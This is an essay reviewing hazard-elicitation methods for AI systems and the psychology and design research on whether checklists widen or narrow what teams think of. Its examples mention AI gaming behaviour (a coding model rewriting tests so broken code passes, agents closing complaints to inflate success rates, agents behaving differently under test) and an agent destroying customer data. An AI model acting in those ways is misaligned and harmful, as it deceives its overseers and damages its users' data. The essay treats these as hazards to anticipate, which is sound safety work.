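# Structured hazard elicitation and novel alignment failures: does it help teams or blind them?

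## What hazard elicitation is and how its results are judged

Hazard elicitation means asking people how a system could cause harm, before it does. Chemical plants, airlines and space agencies have long practised it, and the companies that build advanced AI systems now do too. Engineers, managers or outside experts list the hazards, and the organisation uses the list to decide what to test, what to guard against and whether to go ahead. If a hazard isn't on the list, the organisation usually won't test for it or guard against it.

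Organisations differ in how much help they give the people they ask to identify hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches a company can take, starting from risks that others have already documented or asking experts and other interested people open-ended questions. The simplest open-ended approach is free listing, in which people get only a description of the system and a request to list hazards. Structured elicitation adds a list, a category scheme, a method or a set of questions.

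AI developers have mostly used loosely structured methods. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Some developers also publish threat pathways, which describe how a model's misaligned behaviour could lead to serious harm. Teams can use these pathways as prompts, but people disagree about whether such prompts help a team imagine more hazards or limit it to the ones the prompts name.

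### Alignment failures and agentic risk

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues or does something its developers and users did not intend, for reasons other than lack of ability. Suppose a company trains a coding model by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and the model learns to rewrite the tests so that broken programs pass. The model may be able to repair the programs, but it rewrites the tests because training rewarded any pass, however it was achieved. A model that tries to repair a program and fails has made an ordinary error.

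Agentic risk comes from an AI system that takes many steps with tools and permissions, so it can do damage by acting as well as by what it says. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that an AI agent had destroyed three months of the company's customer data in nine seconds. If a chatbot had only recommended the deletion, someone would have had time to refuse. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that much of the internet blamed Crane.

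The two ideas only partly overlap. An agent might delete a database because it has learned to pursue the wrong goal, because it misread an instruction, or because somebody gave it permissions it never needed. The hazard belongs on the list in every case. A team could overlook it by thinking only about the model's goals, or only about passwords and access rights.

### Ways of eliciting hazards

In free listing, a participant reads about the system and writes down whatever hazards come to mind. Brainstorming is the group version. *Risk management* (2019), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), classifies brainstorming as a technique for eliciting views, but classifies checklists, taxonomies and several step-by-step methods as techniques for identifying risk.

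In a premortem, participants assume that the project has already failed and explain why, whereas in an ordinary critique they discuss what might go wrong. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each participant spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure. Participants then take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all.

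With a checklist, a participant goes through known hazards and asks whether each applies. A taxonomy lists categories instead of individual hazards, and the participant tries to think of hazards in each one.

To build a fault tree, the participant writes one undesired event at the top of a diagram and works backward to the faults that could produce it, alone or in combination. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) includes human and software errors among those faults, as well as broken hardware. Some trees include a residual branch for "all other causes". In the related but simpler fishbone method, the participant sorts causes under headings such as equipment, people and management, and keeps asking "why?" under each.

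Other methods lead the participant through the system step by step. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the participant applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and asks what would follow. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out in detail, has four stages. The team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, asks how each control action could be unsafe, and then works out how each unsafe action could come about. The third stage is the most mechanical. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four possibilities for every action:

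- nobody provides it when it is needed;
- somebody provides it and that causes the hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

In an invented example, a human must approve every deletion an AI agent proposes. The human might withhold approval for data that the company has to erase, approve the deletion of the wrong database, or approve a deletion before a backup has finished. The last question, about duration, helps identify a less obvious problem, which is that an approval might stay valid for hours and let the agent reuse it for deletions nobody has looked at.

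These methods differ in how much information about hazards they give participants. A checklist lists specific hazards, while a taxonomy lists kinds of hazards. A fault tree specifies the final event and leaves the team to identify its causes. STPA supplies questions, but the team's own diagram determines which actions they cover. A premortem supplies no hazards, only the assumption of failure. A result about checklists may therefore not hold for premortems, even though both are forms of structured elicitation.

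### Measuring a list of hazards

Comparing hazard elicitation methods requires a way to score the hazards they produce. Design researchers had the same problem with methods for generating ideas, and Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, proposed scoring quantity, variety, novelty and quality. These measures can be applied to hazards with some changes.

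The number of items is the simplest measure and the easiest to inflate. A team can list "leaks a customer's address" and "leaks a customer's phone number" as two items, or combine them into one, "leaks contact details".

Range is the number of distinct categories of hazard that a list covers. It corresponds to what Shah and colleagues call variety, which they introduced to counterbalance quantity. One of their examples concerns two students who each sketched several machines for collecting golf balls. One student's machines all used some form of shovel and ran on wheels. In the other student's set, every machine collected the balls by a different principle. To score such differences, Shah and colleagues sort the ideas into a tree and give 10 points for each branch at the level of physical principle, 6 for working principle, 3 for the form the design takes and 1 for detail. For a single function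 of the machine,

variety = (10*b*₁ + 6*b*₂ + 3*b*₃ + *b*₄) / *n*

where each *b* is the number of branches at one level and *n* is the number of ideas. A set of 11 ideas with 2, 5, 6 and 4 branches scores 72/11, or about 6.5. Because *n* is in the denominator, near-duplicates drag the score down. Range is a plain count and carries no such penalty.

This scoring system measures novelty as rarity. If *T* ideas address a function and *C* of them share a solution, that solution scores 10 × (*T* − *C*)/*T*. In a student contest with 46 air-powered vehicles, 34 travelled on the ground and 2 on water, so ground travel scored 2.6 and water travel 9.6. By the same formula, a hazard that nine out of ten teams list would score 1, and one that only one team lists would score 9.

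A rare idea may still be a poor one. Three vehicles in that contest tied for the highest novelty score. One, a catapult, went 200 feet, much farther than any other vehicle, while the other two went less than nine feet.

Hazard lists therefore need a severity score, which measures how much harm each hazard would do if it occurred. This replaces the quality score used for designs, which measures feasibility and fit to the specification. The hazards also need to be checked for plausibility, or a team could get the highest score by listing only extreme harms, such as "the agent bankrupts the company", however unlikely they are.

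The remaining measure, overlap between teams, is the share of hazards that two teams both list.

These measures can rank teams differently. In an invented example, two teams review a customer-service agent that can answer questions, issue refunds and edit account records. Team A lists 30 hazards in four categories: wrong answers, offensive replies, leaks of personal data, and customers tricking the agent into refunds. Team B lists only 18, but they cover three of Team A's categories and six others: closing unresolved complaints to improve a success rate, deleting records, staff no longer checking refunds, incomplete logs, errors spreading to other software, and the agent behaving differently under test.

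| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 30 | 18 |
| Range (categories) | 4 | 9 |
| Hazards that no other team lists | 2 | 7 |
| Severe hazards | 8 | 5 |

Team A listed more hazards and more severe ones, while Team B's list had greater range and novelty. Even Team A's lead on severe hazards is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eight could be versions of one data leak, which a single safeguard might deal with.

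Suppose one team lists 30 hazards, the other lists 18, and 8 appear on both lists. The teams have found 40 distinct hazards, with an overlap of 20 percent. A calculation that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping gives 30 × 18 / 8, or about 68 hazards in all, of which neither team found 28. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. If both teams use the same checklist, their work is no longer independent. Their lists will tend to converge and the estimated number of missing hazards will fall, even if neither team has become any better at finding what the checklist omits.

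Range has a weakness too, because it depends on how someone draws the categories. If a researcher splits "leaks of personal data" into six kinds, Team A's range rises from 4 to 9. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity of ideation* makes a similar criticism of the 2003 scoring system, arguing that researchers have no clear method for deciding when two ideas differ and no established novelty score for a whole set. The choice of categories matters most when a researcher scores range with the same taxonomy that one group received as its prompt. That group has already seen the categories it will be scored on, and no group gets credit for hazards outside them.

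### Grades of novelty

A novel failure is one that is neither on the team's list nor a variant of an item on it. This definition covers failures that vary widely in difficulty.

Some hazards missing from a team's list are already known to people elsewhere. Aven (2015) calls such events "unknown knowns" in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*. For example, a team may never have heard of a model rewriting its own tests, but a well-read colleague could quickly tell them about it.

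Others are new combinations of known parts. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and ferry traffic stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks. Every part had worked as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas use cases like this to argue that a search for broken components will miss accidents caused by interactions between working ones.

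Then there are failures that nobody has described, Aven's "unknown unknowns". No example is possible, since describing one would remove it from the class.

Aven also counts as surprises events that people considered and judged too improbable to matter. These are a different problem, because the team did think of the hazard and the mistake came later, when someone assessed it.

Most studies can test only whether people find hazards that somebody has already described, because researchers score each list against an answer key, usually an expert's list, a set of planted defects or the combined answers of all participants. A researcher can get closer to testing for new combinations by giving analysts a system that later had an accident and not telling them about it, but the researcher still knows the answer. The only real test for failures nobody has described is to keep the list and wait to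 see which failures occur. Incident records are of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract public attention, and they treat identifying unprecedented events as an open problem.

### Two claims about prompts

One argument for prompts is that people under time pressure list only what comes to mind, which is a small part of what they know. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, write that organisations without a structured approach "will likely miss risks". They also argue that a category scheme can expose gaps. One of their examples is a typology by Google DeepMind researchers that classifies scenarios by the technical source of misalignment and the route by which it leads to catastrophe. The sources include specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of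 its objective but defeats the purpose, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fitted its training but goes wrong in new situations. When the researchers sorted published scenarios into these categories, they found none in which goal misgeneralisation led to catastrophe through the interaction of several AI systems. On this view, a prompt can lead a team beyond the hazards already on record by showing them a gap like this and getting them to think about what might fill it.

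Prompts may also bring out what people know but haven't said. Klein recalls a premortem on software for military planners in which a team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

The case against prompts is that they limit the search. People look within the categories they are given and feel finished once every category has an entry. Several writers who recommend structured methods acknowledge part of this. Koessler and Schuett warn that a fishbone diagram missing an important category will also miss the causes that belong there, and they advise companies never to rely on a single taxonomy. NASA cautions in the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a fault tree covers only the faults its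 analyst considers realistic. Ziosi and colleagues repeat the worry that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness.

The fact that a checklist omits some hazards doesn't mean people would have found them without it. These warnings therefore don't establish the critics' stronger claim, that a team with a checklist finds fewer of the omitted hazards than it would have found unaided. Settling that claim requires comparing results with and without a checklist, and counting the listed hazards separately from the omitted ones.

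Counting only the total number of hazards can hide a checklist's effect on what a team finds outside it. For example, a team working by free listing might find 10 hazards that are on a certain checklist and 6 that are not, while a similar team using the checklist finds 18 and 3. The total rises from 16 to 21, as supporters of prompts would expect, but the number of hazards from outside the checklist halves, which is what critics would expect. Whether the checklist was worth using would then depend on how severe the extra and lost hazards were, and whether anyone had another way of finding the lost ones.

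## Theory: how a prompt can widen or narrow what comes to mind

Both claims about prompts rest on assumptions about memory. In word-list experiments with different kinds of prompt, psychologists have found that cues can make some memories easier to recall and others harder.

### Category cues

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) reports an experiment in which 929 high-school students in the Toronto area listened to recorded word lists. Each category name came just before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Immediately afterwards, half the students wrote down all the words they could remember on blank lines, and the other half did so on answer sheets printed with the category names.

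The category names helped most with the longest and most varied list, which had one word from each of 48 categories. Students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them. The students without the names recalled more words once they got them too, so many of the missing words were still in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. Lucky guesses explain little of the difference. On one list, where students with the names wrote 3.1 more words than the others, guessing would have produced only about 0.16 correct answers.

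The names helped students recall words from more categories. On lists with two or four words per category, students with and without the names recalled the same average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all. A taxonomy of hazards that worked in the same way would help a team think of more kinds of hazard, but wouldn't make it search any one kind more thoroughly. It would also be of little use for a system with few kinds of hazard, because the names made no reliable difference when a list had only three categories.

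These results are good evidence for using prompts, but they have a large gap. The answer sheets named every category on the list, so the experiment can't show what happens to a category that a prompt omits.

### Part-list cueing

In 1968 the psychologist Slamecka tried a different kind of cue. He gave people half the words from a list they had just studied and asked them to recall the rest. He expected the words to help, assuming that people link the items on a list as they study it (Wallner and Bäuml, 2021, *Self-paced part-list cuing*). Instead, people who were given half the list recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who were given no words. Psychologists call this effect part-list cueing.

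It has held up well. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 109 samples with 5,605 participants. The loss averaged about half a standard deviation in published experiments, and as few as four cues have produced it. Thirteen unpublished samples showed a smaller loss of 0.18 standard deviations, so the published figure is probably somewhat too high. Researchers count only the words that nobody received as cues, so the loss corresponds to the critics' claim about omitted hazards.

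There are three main explanations, which Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, compare:

- **Blocking.** Seeing the cue words strengthens them in memory, and they keep coming to mind in place of the others.
- **Inhibition.** People silently retrieve the cue words as they read them, and this weakens the competing words themselves.
- **Strategy disruption.** People have their own order for going through the list, and the cues force them out of it.

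Suppose a reviewer reads "leaks personal data" on a checklist. Under blocking, the reviewer keeps coming back to data leaks. Under inhibition, other hazards become harder to think of, even after the checklist is gone. Under disruption, the reviewer loses track of a plan to follow a customer's request from login to refund.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to remove the cues and test people again. If the cues only disrupted a strategy, recall should recover. Lehmer and Bäuml report that it recovered when people had studied the words in a way that linked them closely, but not when they had gone through an unconnected list once. They conclude that disruption matters more for well-organised material, and blocking and inhibition matter more for loosely organised material. Not every experiment has reproduced this pattern. If it carries over to hazards, an engineer who knows a system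 thoroughly should find it easier to recall other hazards after putting a checklist aside, while a newcomer might not.

Cues can even help recall after a long delay. In one experiment that Lehmer and Bäuml describe, giving people part of the studied material as cues impaired their recall of the rest after a few minutes but improved it after 48 hours. They attribute the improvement to the cues bringing back the setting in which people learned the material, which helps once that setting has faded from memory. Pepe and colleagues also found that the impairment shrinks as the delay grows. These findings seriously limit the critics' case, because most of what a team knows about hazards is months or years old.

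### Idea generation as repeated search

People listing hazards have no studied list to recall. *How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) offers a model closer to their task, which treats idea generation as a repeated search of associative memory. In each search, a person first activates some relevant knowledge and then produces ideas from it. Some searches yield nothing, and these failures help regulate the process.

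Thinking about an agent's refund tool might activate what a reviewer knows about fraud, spending limits and duplicate payments. The reviewer uses that knowledge to think of a few hazards, runs out of ideas and then starts a new search on another topic. A prompt can affect where each new search starts. Nijstad and Stroebe argue that other people's ideas help activate relevant knowledge, and Nijstad et al. (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, found that seeing such ideas made people quicker to move from one category to another. When the ideas were shown in clusters, people's own ideas were more clustered too, so the way a checklist groups its items may influence the order in which a team thinks of hazards.

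Under the model, prompts could also narrow a search without impairing memory. A meeting has a fixed length, so each search that starts from the checklist leaves less time for searches that start elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that people working unaided stay within a few categories. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, reanalysed lists that students had made of what mattered to them in a decision. In one study, students listed on average 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. If categories had made no difference, those figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. The results overstate the clustering because the researchers ranked each student's categories by the same counts they then compared, and chance alone would leave some categories fuller than others.

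### A calculation with ten categories

An invented example shows how widening and narrowing can happen together. Suppose a system has ten categories of hazard, and a person working by free listing has a 0.4 chance of reaching each one. On average, that person reaches 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 categories. Now suppose a prompt covers five of the categories. It raises the chance of reaching each of those to 0.9 and lowers the chance for each of the other five to 0.2. The expected range is

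5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.5 + 1.0 = 5.5

The range rises by 1.5, but the number of unlisted categories the person reaches falls from 2.0 to 1.0. If the prompt doesn't suppress the unlisted categories, the chance of reaching each one stays at 0.4, and the range is 4.5 + 2.0 = 6.5.

Even if this prompt kept the person from thinking of any unlisted category, they would still reach 4.5 categories on average, more than by free listing. A prompt with the same effects that covered only two categories would give an expected range of 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.4, below the unaided figure.

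The result also changes when several people pool their lists. If four people work independently and each has a chance *p* of reaching a category, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

| Condition | One person: unlisted categories | One person: range | Four people: unlisted categories | Four people: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free listing | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Prompt that suppresses the rest | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
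| Prompt that leaves the rest alone | 2.0 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 9.4 |

The same prompt raises the number of categories one person thinks of from 4.0 to 5.5 but lowers the total for a team of four from 8.7 to 8.0. Four people listing freely already cover most of the categories the prompt lists, so it adds little, and it makes all four less likely to think of the same five categories. Members of a real team think more alike than this assumes, which would lower the free-listing total and could reverse the result. But a trial that tests people one at a time could still favour a prompt that makes a team worse.

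### Form, timing and who sees the prompt

The memory experiments suggest that category names are safer prompts than specific hazards. A category name can start a search without supplying an answer that keeps coming back to mind, so it should cause less blocking. It should also cause less inhibition, if inhibition comes from silently retrieving the items on the list. Strategy disruption could still occur, because a list of headings also imposes an order.

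Bond and colleagues compared the two forms on a task other than word recall, asking MBA students what mattered in choosing a business school. Some students had only blank lines, some had headings such as "professional costs", and some had four sample objectives, three of them about reputation or ranking. Each student then ticked the relevant objectives on a list of 28, which showed what they had missed. Students with headings wrote longer lists than unaided students (12.7 objectives against 9.2), but both groups missed an average of 7.9. The headings seem to have added detail without making the lists more complete, which weakens the case for relying on the 1966 experiment.

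Students with samples missed 10.8, which was 2.9 more than unaided students missed. The difference looks like part-list cueing, but some of it may come from the scoring. Unaided students thought of about 2.2 of the four samples themselves. If students given the samples didn't count them as their own, that could account for up to 2.2 of the 2.9 extra misses. Bond and colleagues describe no correction for this.

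All three explanations of part-list cueing imply that a prompt should do less damage once people have written down what they can reach unaided. Wallner and Bäuml tested this by letting some students choose when to see the cues. Students who saw them at the start recalled 37 percent of the words not used as cues, against 49 percent for students who saw no cues. Those who chose their own moment waited about 50 seconds on average, by which time they would have recalled most of what they could, and finished with 47 percent. A second experiment gave a similar result. Late cues did no measurable harm, but they didn't help people recall more of the other words either. A late checklist should therefore be useful mainly for the hazards it lists.

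Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) report a similar result for design ideas in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*. People who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories of solution than people who saw them after twenty minutes. The paper's explanation is that people usually think of common ideas first, and early examples already include ideas they would otherwise have listed themselves. This explanation doesn't require suppression or design fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example. Counting omitted hazards separately would distinguish this effect from real narrowing.

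A late prompt also gives people a second attempt, which may help by itself. In another of Bond and colleagues' experiments, 295 MBA students listed what they wanted from an internship and then tried to add to the list. When simply asked to review it, they added 0.55 objectives on average. When they were also told that people usually list less than half of what matters to them, they added 2.77. With category headings as well, they added 3.56, but that further increase was not reliable. A fair trial of a late checklist would need a comparison group that gets the same warning and extra time but no checklist.

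Giving everyone the same prompt at the start makes team members' blind spots overlap. In the invented example, the team of four would reach 8.8 categories if two people used the suppressing prompt and two listed freely. That is slightly more than if all four listed freely, and clearly more than the 8.0 they reach if all four use the prompt. Talking too early may have a similar effect. Lehmer and Bäuml note that groups recalling a list together remember less than the same number of people recalling it separately and combining their lists. The leading explanation is that each person's answers disrupt the others' search. Brown and Paulus (2002), in *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, used computer simulations of associative memory to study how groups generate ideas, and recommend written exchange, mixed groups and alternating between solitary and group work.

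### Recalling words and imagining failures

Participants in a word experiment have seen every correct answer a few minutes earlier, whereas hazard elicitation draws on general knowledge, where the evidence for part-list cueing is much less consistent. Pepe and colleagues describe one study in which naming some US states did not impair recall of the others and another in which it did. They also cite evidence that the loss occurs only when the cues come from the same category as the missing items. A checklist of data leaks might therefore make people less likely to think of other data leaks without affecting whether they think of an agent behaving differently under test. The word experiments don't establish the fall from 0.4 to 0.2 in the calculation, which remains an assumption.

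Memory is also only part of the task. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, found that people who were better at producing ideas came up with more options, and more varied ones, for loosely defined decisions, even after allowing for other mental abilities. This skill probably also helps people foresee failures that combine familiar parts, like the anti-theft devices that stranded cars on ferries. A prompt might remind an engineer that ferries move cars while their engines are off, but the engineer still has to connect that fact with the way the device detects theft.

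Some answers that word experiments count as errors are also ones a hazard team would want. On one of Tulving and Pearlstone's lists, students given category names wrote an average of 2.6 words that fitted a category but had not been on the list, compared with 1.2 for students without the names. The names apparently led students to generate words as well as recall them. But the words they generated were ordinary members of familiar categories, which are very different from failures that nobody has described.

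## Experiments on examples and on groups generating ideas

For more than three decades, design researchers have tested how seeing an example affects the ideas people then produce. Their experiments resemble hazard elicitation more closely than word-list experiments do, because participants have to come up with new ideas instead of recalling words. Most participants were students, and nearly all worked alone.

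### Copying a flawed example

The term "design fixation" comes from Jansson and Smith (1991). They gave senior mechanical engineering students and practising engineers problems such as designing a car-mounted bicycle rack or a measuring cup for blind cooks. Some participants also received a drawing of one solution, supposedly to show them how to present their own. The drawings had features that conflicted with the brief. Condoor and LaVoie (2007) report in *Design Fixation* that people who saw a drawing reproduced those features more often than people who had only the brief.

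The practising engineers also fixated, but there were only thirteen of them, according to an anonymous online outline of the 1991 paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023). Condoor and LaVoie describe one later replication that failed with architecture and industrial design students at the start of their training, and another that succeeded with advanced mechanical engineering students. One suggested explanation is that people fixate more when an example uses principles from their own discipline. If so, a checklist of software faults might cause more fixation in a software engineer than in a lawyer.

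In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) tested people who might be expected to avoid fixation, mostly engineering academics attending a workshop on how designers think. Participants had 45 minutes to design a quick peanut sheller for places such as Haiti and West Africa, where users would have no electricity. The researchers offered a prize for the most solutions. Nine people had only the brief, while another twelve also saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells. The press was costly, hard to control and unable to separate the nuts from the broken shells.

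The people who saw the press produced fewer ideas than those who did not, used a larger share of its eight features, and proposed more petrol-powered designs. Yet on average they thought the example had helped them. Even an expert team's opinion of its checklist is therefore poor evidence that the checklist worked.

Ten more academics saw the press together with a page of help that described the functions a sheller must perform and gave some analogies, a rough calculation and a list of available energy sources. Linsey and colleagues conclude that this material reduced fixation. On average, this group did fixate less than the group that saw only the press, but none of the differences were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

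The measure of range also favoured the group that received help, because Linsey and colleagues counted how many kinds of energy source each person used, and only that group had been given a list of energy sources. A higher count could mean that the list helped people think beyond the petrol engine, or only that they copied from the list too. The help doesn't appear to have fully offset the harm from seeing the example press, since people who never saw it still produced the most ideas on average.

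### What happens to ideas unlike the example

The critics' claim about prompts concerns the ideas that people fail to have, which are harder to count than copied features. *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, by Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, gives figures for both. In two experiments, a total of 303 engineering students at the University of Cambridge had to find ways for people to avoid needing a series of larger bicycles as they grow. The students had three minutes to think and ten minutes to sketch and describe their ideas.

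In the first experiment, one of six groups of students saw no example. The other five saw a modular bike with swappable parts of different sizes. Four of those five also received an instruction about the bike's features, ranging from a ban on using them to a requirement to use them. The table gives results for four of the six groups.

| | No example | Example, features banned | Example, no instruction | Example, features required |
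|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for bikes | 40 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Other ideas | 27 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Ideas containing a feature of the example's structure | 12% | 8% | 11% | 57% |

Each group had 26 to 28 students. Students who saw the example with no instruction produced about as many bike ideas as students who saw no example (1.33 against 1.43 per student), but far fewer other ideas (0.15 against 0.96).

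Time spent sketching may explain some of that loss. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that students without an example often described an idea in words and skipped the sketch, which left them time for more ideas. Sketching could have reduced the other students' non-bike ideas while hardly affecting their bike ideas if most students think of bikes first and then run out of time. The researchers had also introduced the drawing as an example of how to present ideas, which some students may have taken as a hint to draw a bike.

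The second experiment used a telescopic bike and produced a similar drop. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared its students with the same 28 people who saw no example in the first experiment, so the two experiments are not fully independent.

The instructions mattered less than the example. Students used its features when encouraged or required to. Banning the features made no reliable difference in either experiment, though in the first there was little copying to prevent. The ban also didn't bring back the other ideas, and the 26 students in that group had only six of them. This suggests that giving a workshop a checklist and asking people to think beyond it may not be enough. However, the ban covered only the features of one bike, so a student could obey it by drawing a different bike. Asking people to name hazards that fit none of the listed categories would be a more direct remedy, but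 this experiment didn't test that.

Other researchers have had more success with instructions. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) in which telling people to avoid repeating an example's flaws worked, but only warning them about the flaws did not. *Need something different?* (2020) compares written examples with pictures. Pictures made people's ideas less original, and an instruction to avoid the examples reduced that harm without raising originality above the level of people who saw none. The results suggest that, under some conditions, unoriginal examples combined with an instruction to avoid them can help people move on to more novel ideas. Since most hazard checklists consist of words, results obtained with drawings may overstate the danger that checklists make ideas less original.

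An example can also draw people away from an alternative approach. In the telescopic-bike experiment, students encouraged to use the example produced fewer modular designs than students given no instruction, an average of 0.16 compared with 0.35. Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed this only after their planned analysis, and the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. In a separate experiment by Vasconcelos and others, each type of example encouraged ideas similar to itself and discouraged those similar to the alternative.

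### Fewer categories but more novel ideas

The broadest evidence comes from *Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), which combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories than people who saw none, but their ideas were more novel. The more closely people copied the examples, the better their solutions tended to be.

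Sio and colleagues found that the gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer examples and when those examples were less common. A single uncommon example worked best. They suggest that such an example leads people to explore one remote part of a problem in depth, rather than move between parts, and so to find ideas that others miss.

Supporters of prompts can cite the gain in novelty and critics the loss of range, but neither finding settles their disagreement about hazards. Suppose a workshop leader shows a team one unusual hazard, an agent that closes difficult complaints unresolved to improve its success rate. The team might then think of agents that steer customers away from the feedback form, reopen old cases to solve them again, or mark abandoned chats as successes. Few other teams would list these hazards, so they would score well on novelty. But they all belong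 to one category, and the team might never consider deleted records or leaked data.

Novelty in these studies also differs from novelty in hazard elicitation. A novel failure can't be a variant of something already on the team's list, whereas design researchers often score an idea as novel if few other participants had it. Under that scoring, copying can raise novelty. If 10 ideas in a pool of 100 use the approach of an uncommon example, each scores 10 × (100 − 10)/100 = 9 by Shah and colleagues' formula, even if 8 of them came from people who saw the example. A solution that appears 60 times scores only 4. Unless researchers exclude the example's own features from the novelty score, part of the gain could come from copying.

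The finding about uncommon examples gives little support to ordinary checklists, which usually contain many items, most of them familiar. A single detailed threat pathway is more like the examples that helped designers. If the result carries over, an unusual pathway should help a team explore related pathways in depth, and a long list of well-known hazards should help less. Neither would be a good way to widen the range of hazards the team comes up with.

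An example's effect also depends on its content. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, argue that some examples restrict people to familiar kinds of solution, while others can stimulate them. This helps explain why individual studies disagree. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that researchers had manipulated 14 variables across them and that methods and results varied greatly.

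A prompt can also suggest a way of searching without supplying an answer. Linsey and colleagues describe an experiment by Dahl and Moreau (2002) in which people produced more original designs when the researchers encouraged them to use many analogies and gave them no example. HAZOP's guidewords and STPA's questions are prompts of this kind, so the results for drawings of bikes and peanut shellers may not apply to them.

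### Fixation on one's own first idea

Most of these experiments assume that nothing constrains the ideas of people who aren't shown an example. Leahy, Daly and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Design fixation from initial examples* (2020). Half of their beginning engineering students saw an example, while the other half designed their own first solution. Everyone then generated ideas alone for 30 minutes. About 120 students worked on either a spill-proof coffee cup or a car-mounted bicycle rack, according to the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020).

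The students without an example produced more designs than the others, but their designs stayed closer to their own first idea than the others' designs did to the example. Reviewers who list hazards freely may therefore fixate on their own first idea. A reviewer who first thinks of a data leak could spend much of the session on data leaks, even without having seen a checklist.

The comparison isn't quite even. Two ideas from the same person usually resemble each other more than either resembles a stranger's drawing, because they come from the same knowledge and habits. The students without an example might have scored higher for this reason alone, even if their first idea didn't influence the later ones. The result also doesn't show which group covered more categories overall, which is the comparison a hazard team would need.

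*Whose ideas are most fixating, your own or other people's* deals with part of this problem. Engineering students faced ten structural design tasks on a computer. One group solved the first five themselves, and the other watched someone else solve them. In the last five, those who had solved the earlier tasks stuck to their own solutions more often than the watchers stuck to the solutions they had seen. Both groups had met earlier solutions to the same sort of task, so this is better evidence that people hold on to their own ideas more firmly than to other people's.

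Condoor and LaVoie observed something similar when they asked engineers and students to design toys for blind children without showing them any models. Every tory required the use of hands, and nobody proposed a toy controlled by voice. One aircraft engineer began by listing the five senses and crossing out those a blind child could not use. The engineer's six designs drew on touch, hearing and smell, but nearly all were closer to games than toys, even though the engineer had tried to avoid games. The last "toy" this engineer remembered playing with was Monopoly. Listing the senses had increased the range of senses the designs used, but not the range of play they offered. These were preliminary observations with no comparison group.

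Prompts may help people move away from a first idea. Leahy and colleagues gave both groups another 30 minutes with Design Heuristics, a set of prompts that suggest different directions for a design, and both groups became less fixated. In *Overcoming Design Fixation in Idea Generation*, students brainstormed and then used the same 77 prompts, and judges rated their later ideas as more creative and less similar to the initial ones. But people might move away from their first idea in a second session anyway, just as the MBA students found more internship objectives when asked to try again. Leahy and colleagues gave the prompts to everyone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of more time.

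These findings weaken one common argument against checklists, because if people fixate with or without a prompt, a narrow list from a team with a checklist doesn't prove that the checklist narrowed it. The findings don't overturn the Cambridge results, though, in which students without an example came up with far more ideas that weren't bikes. And when several people list ideas freely, each may fixate on a different first idea, so their combined list can still be broad.

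### Groups that talk and groups that pool their lists

Different starting points help only if people work apart for long enough to use them. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, compared groups that brainstormed aloud with equal numbers of people who worked alone. They combined the lists of those who worked alone, counting duplicates once, and found that these people produced more ideas in total than the groups did.

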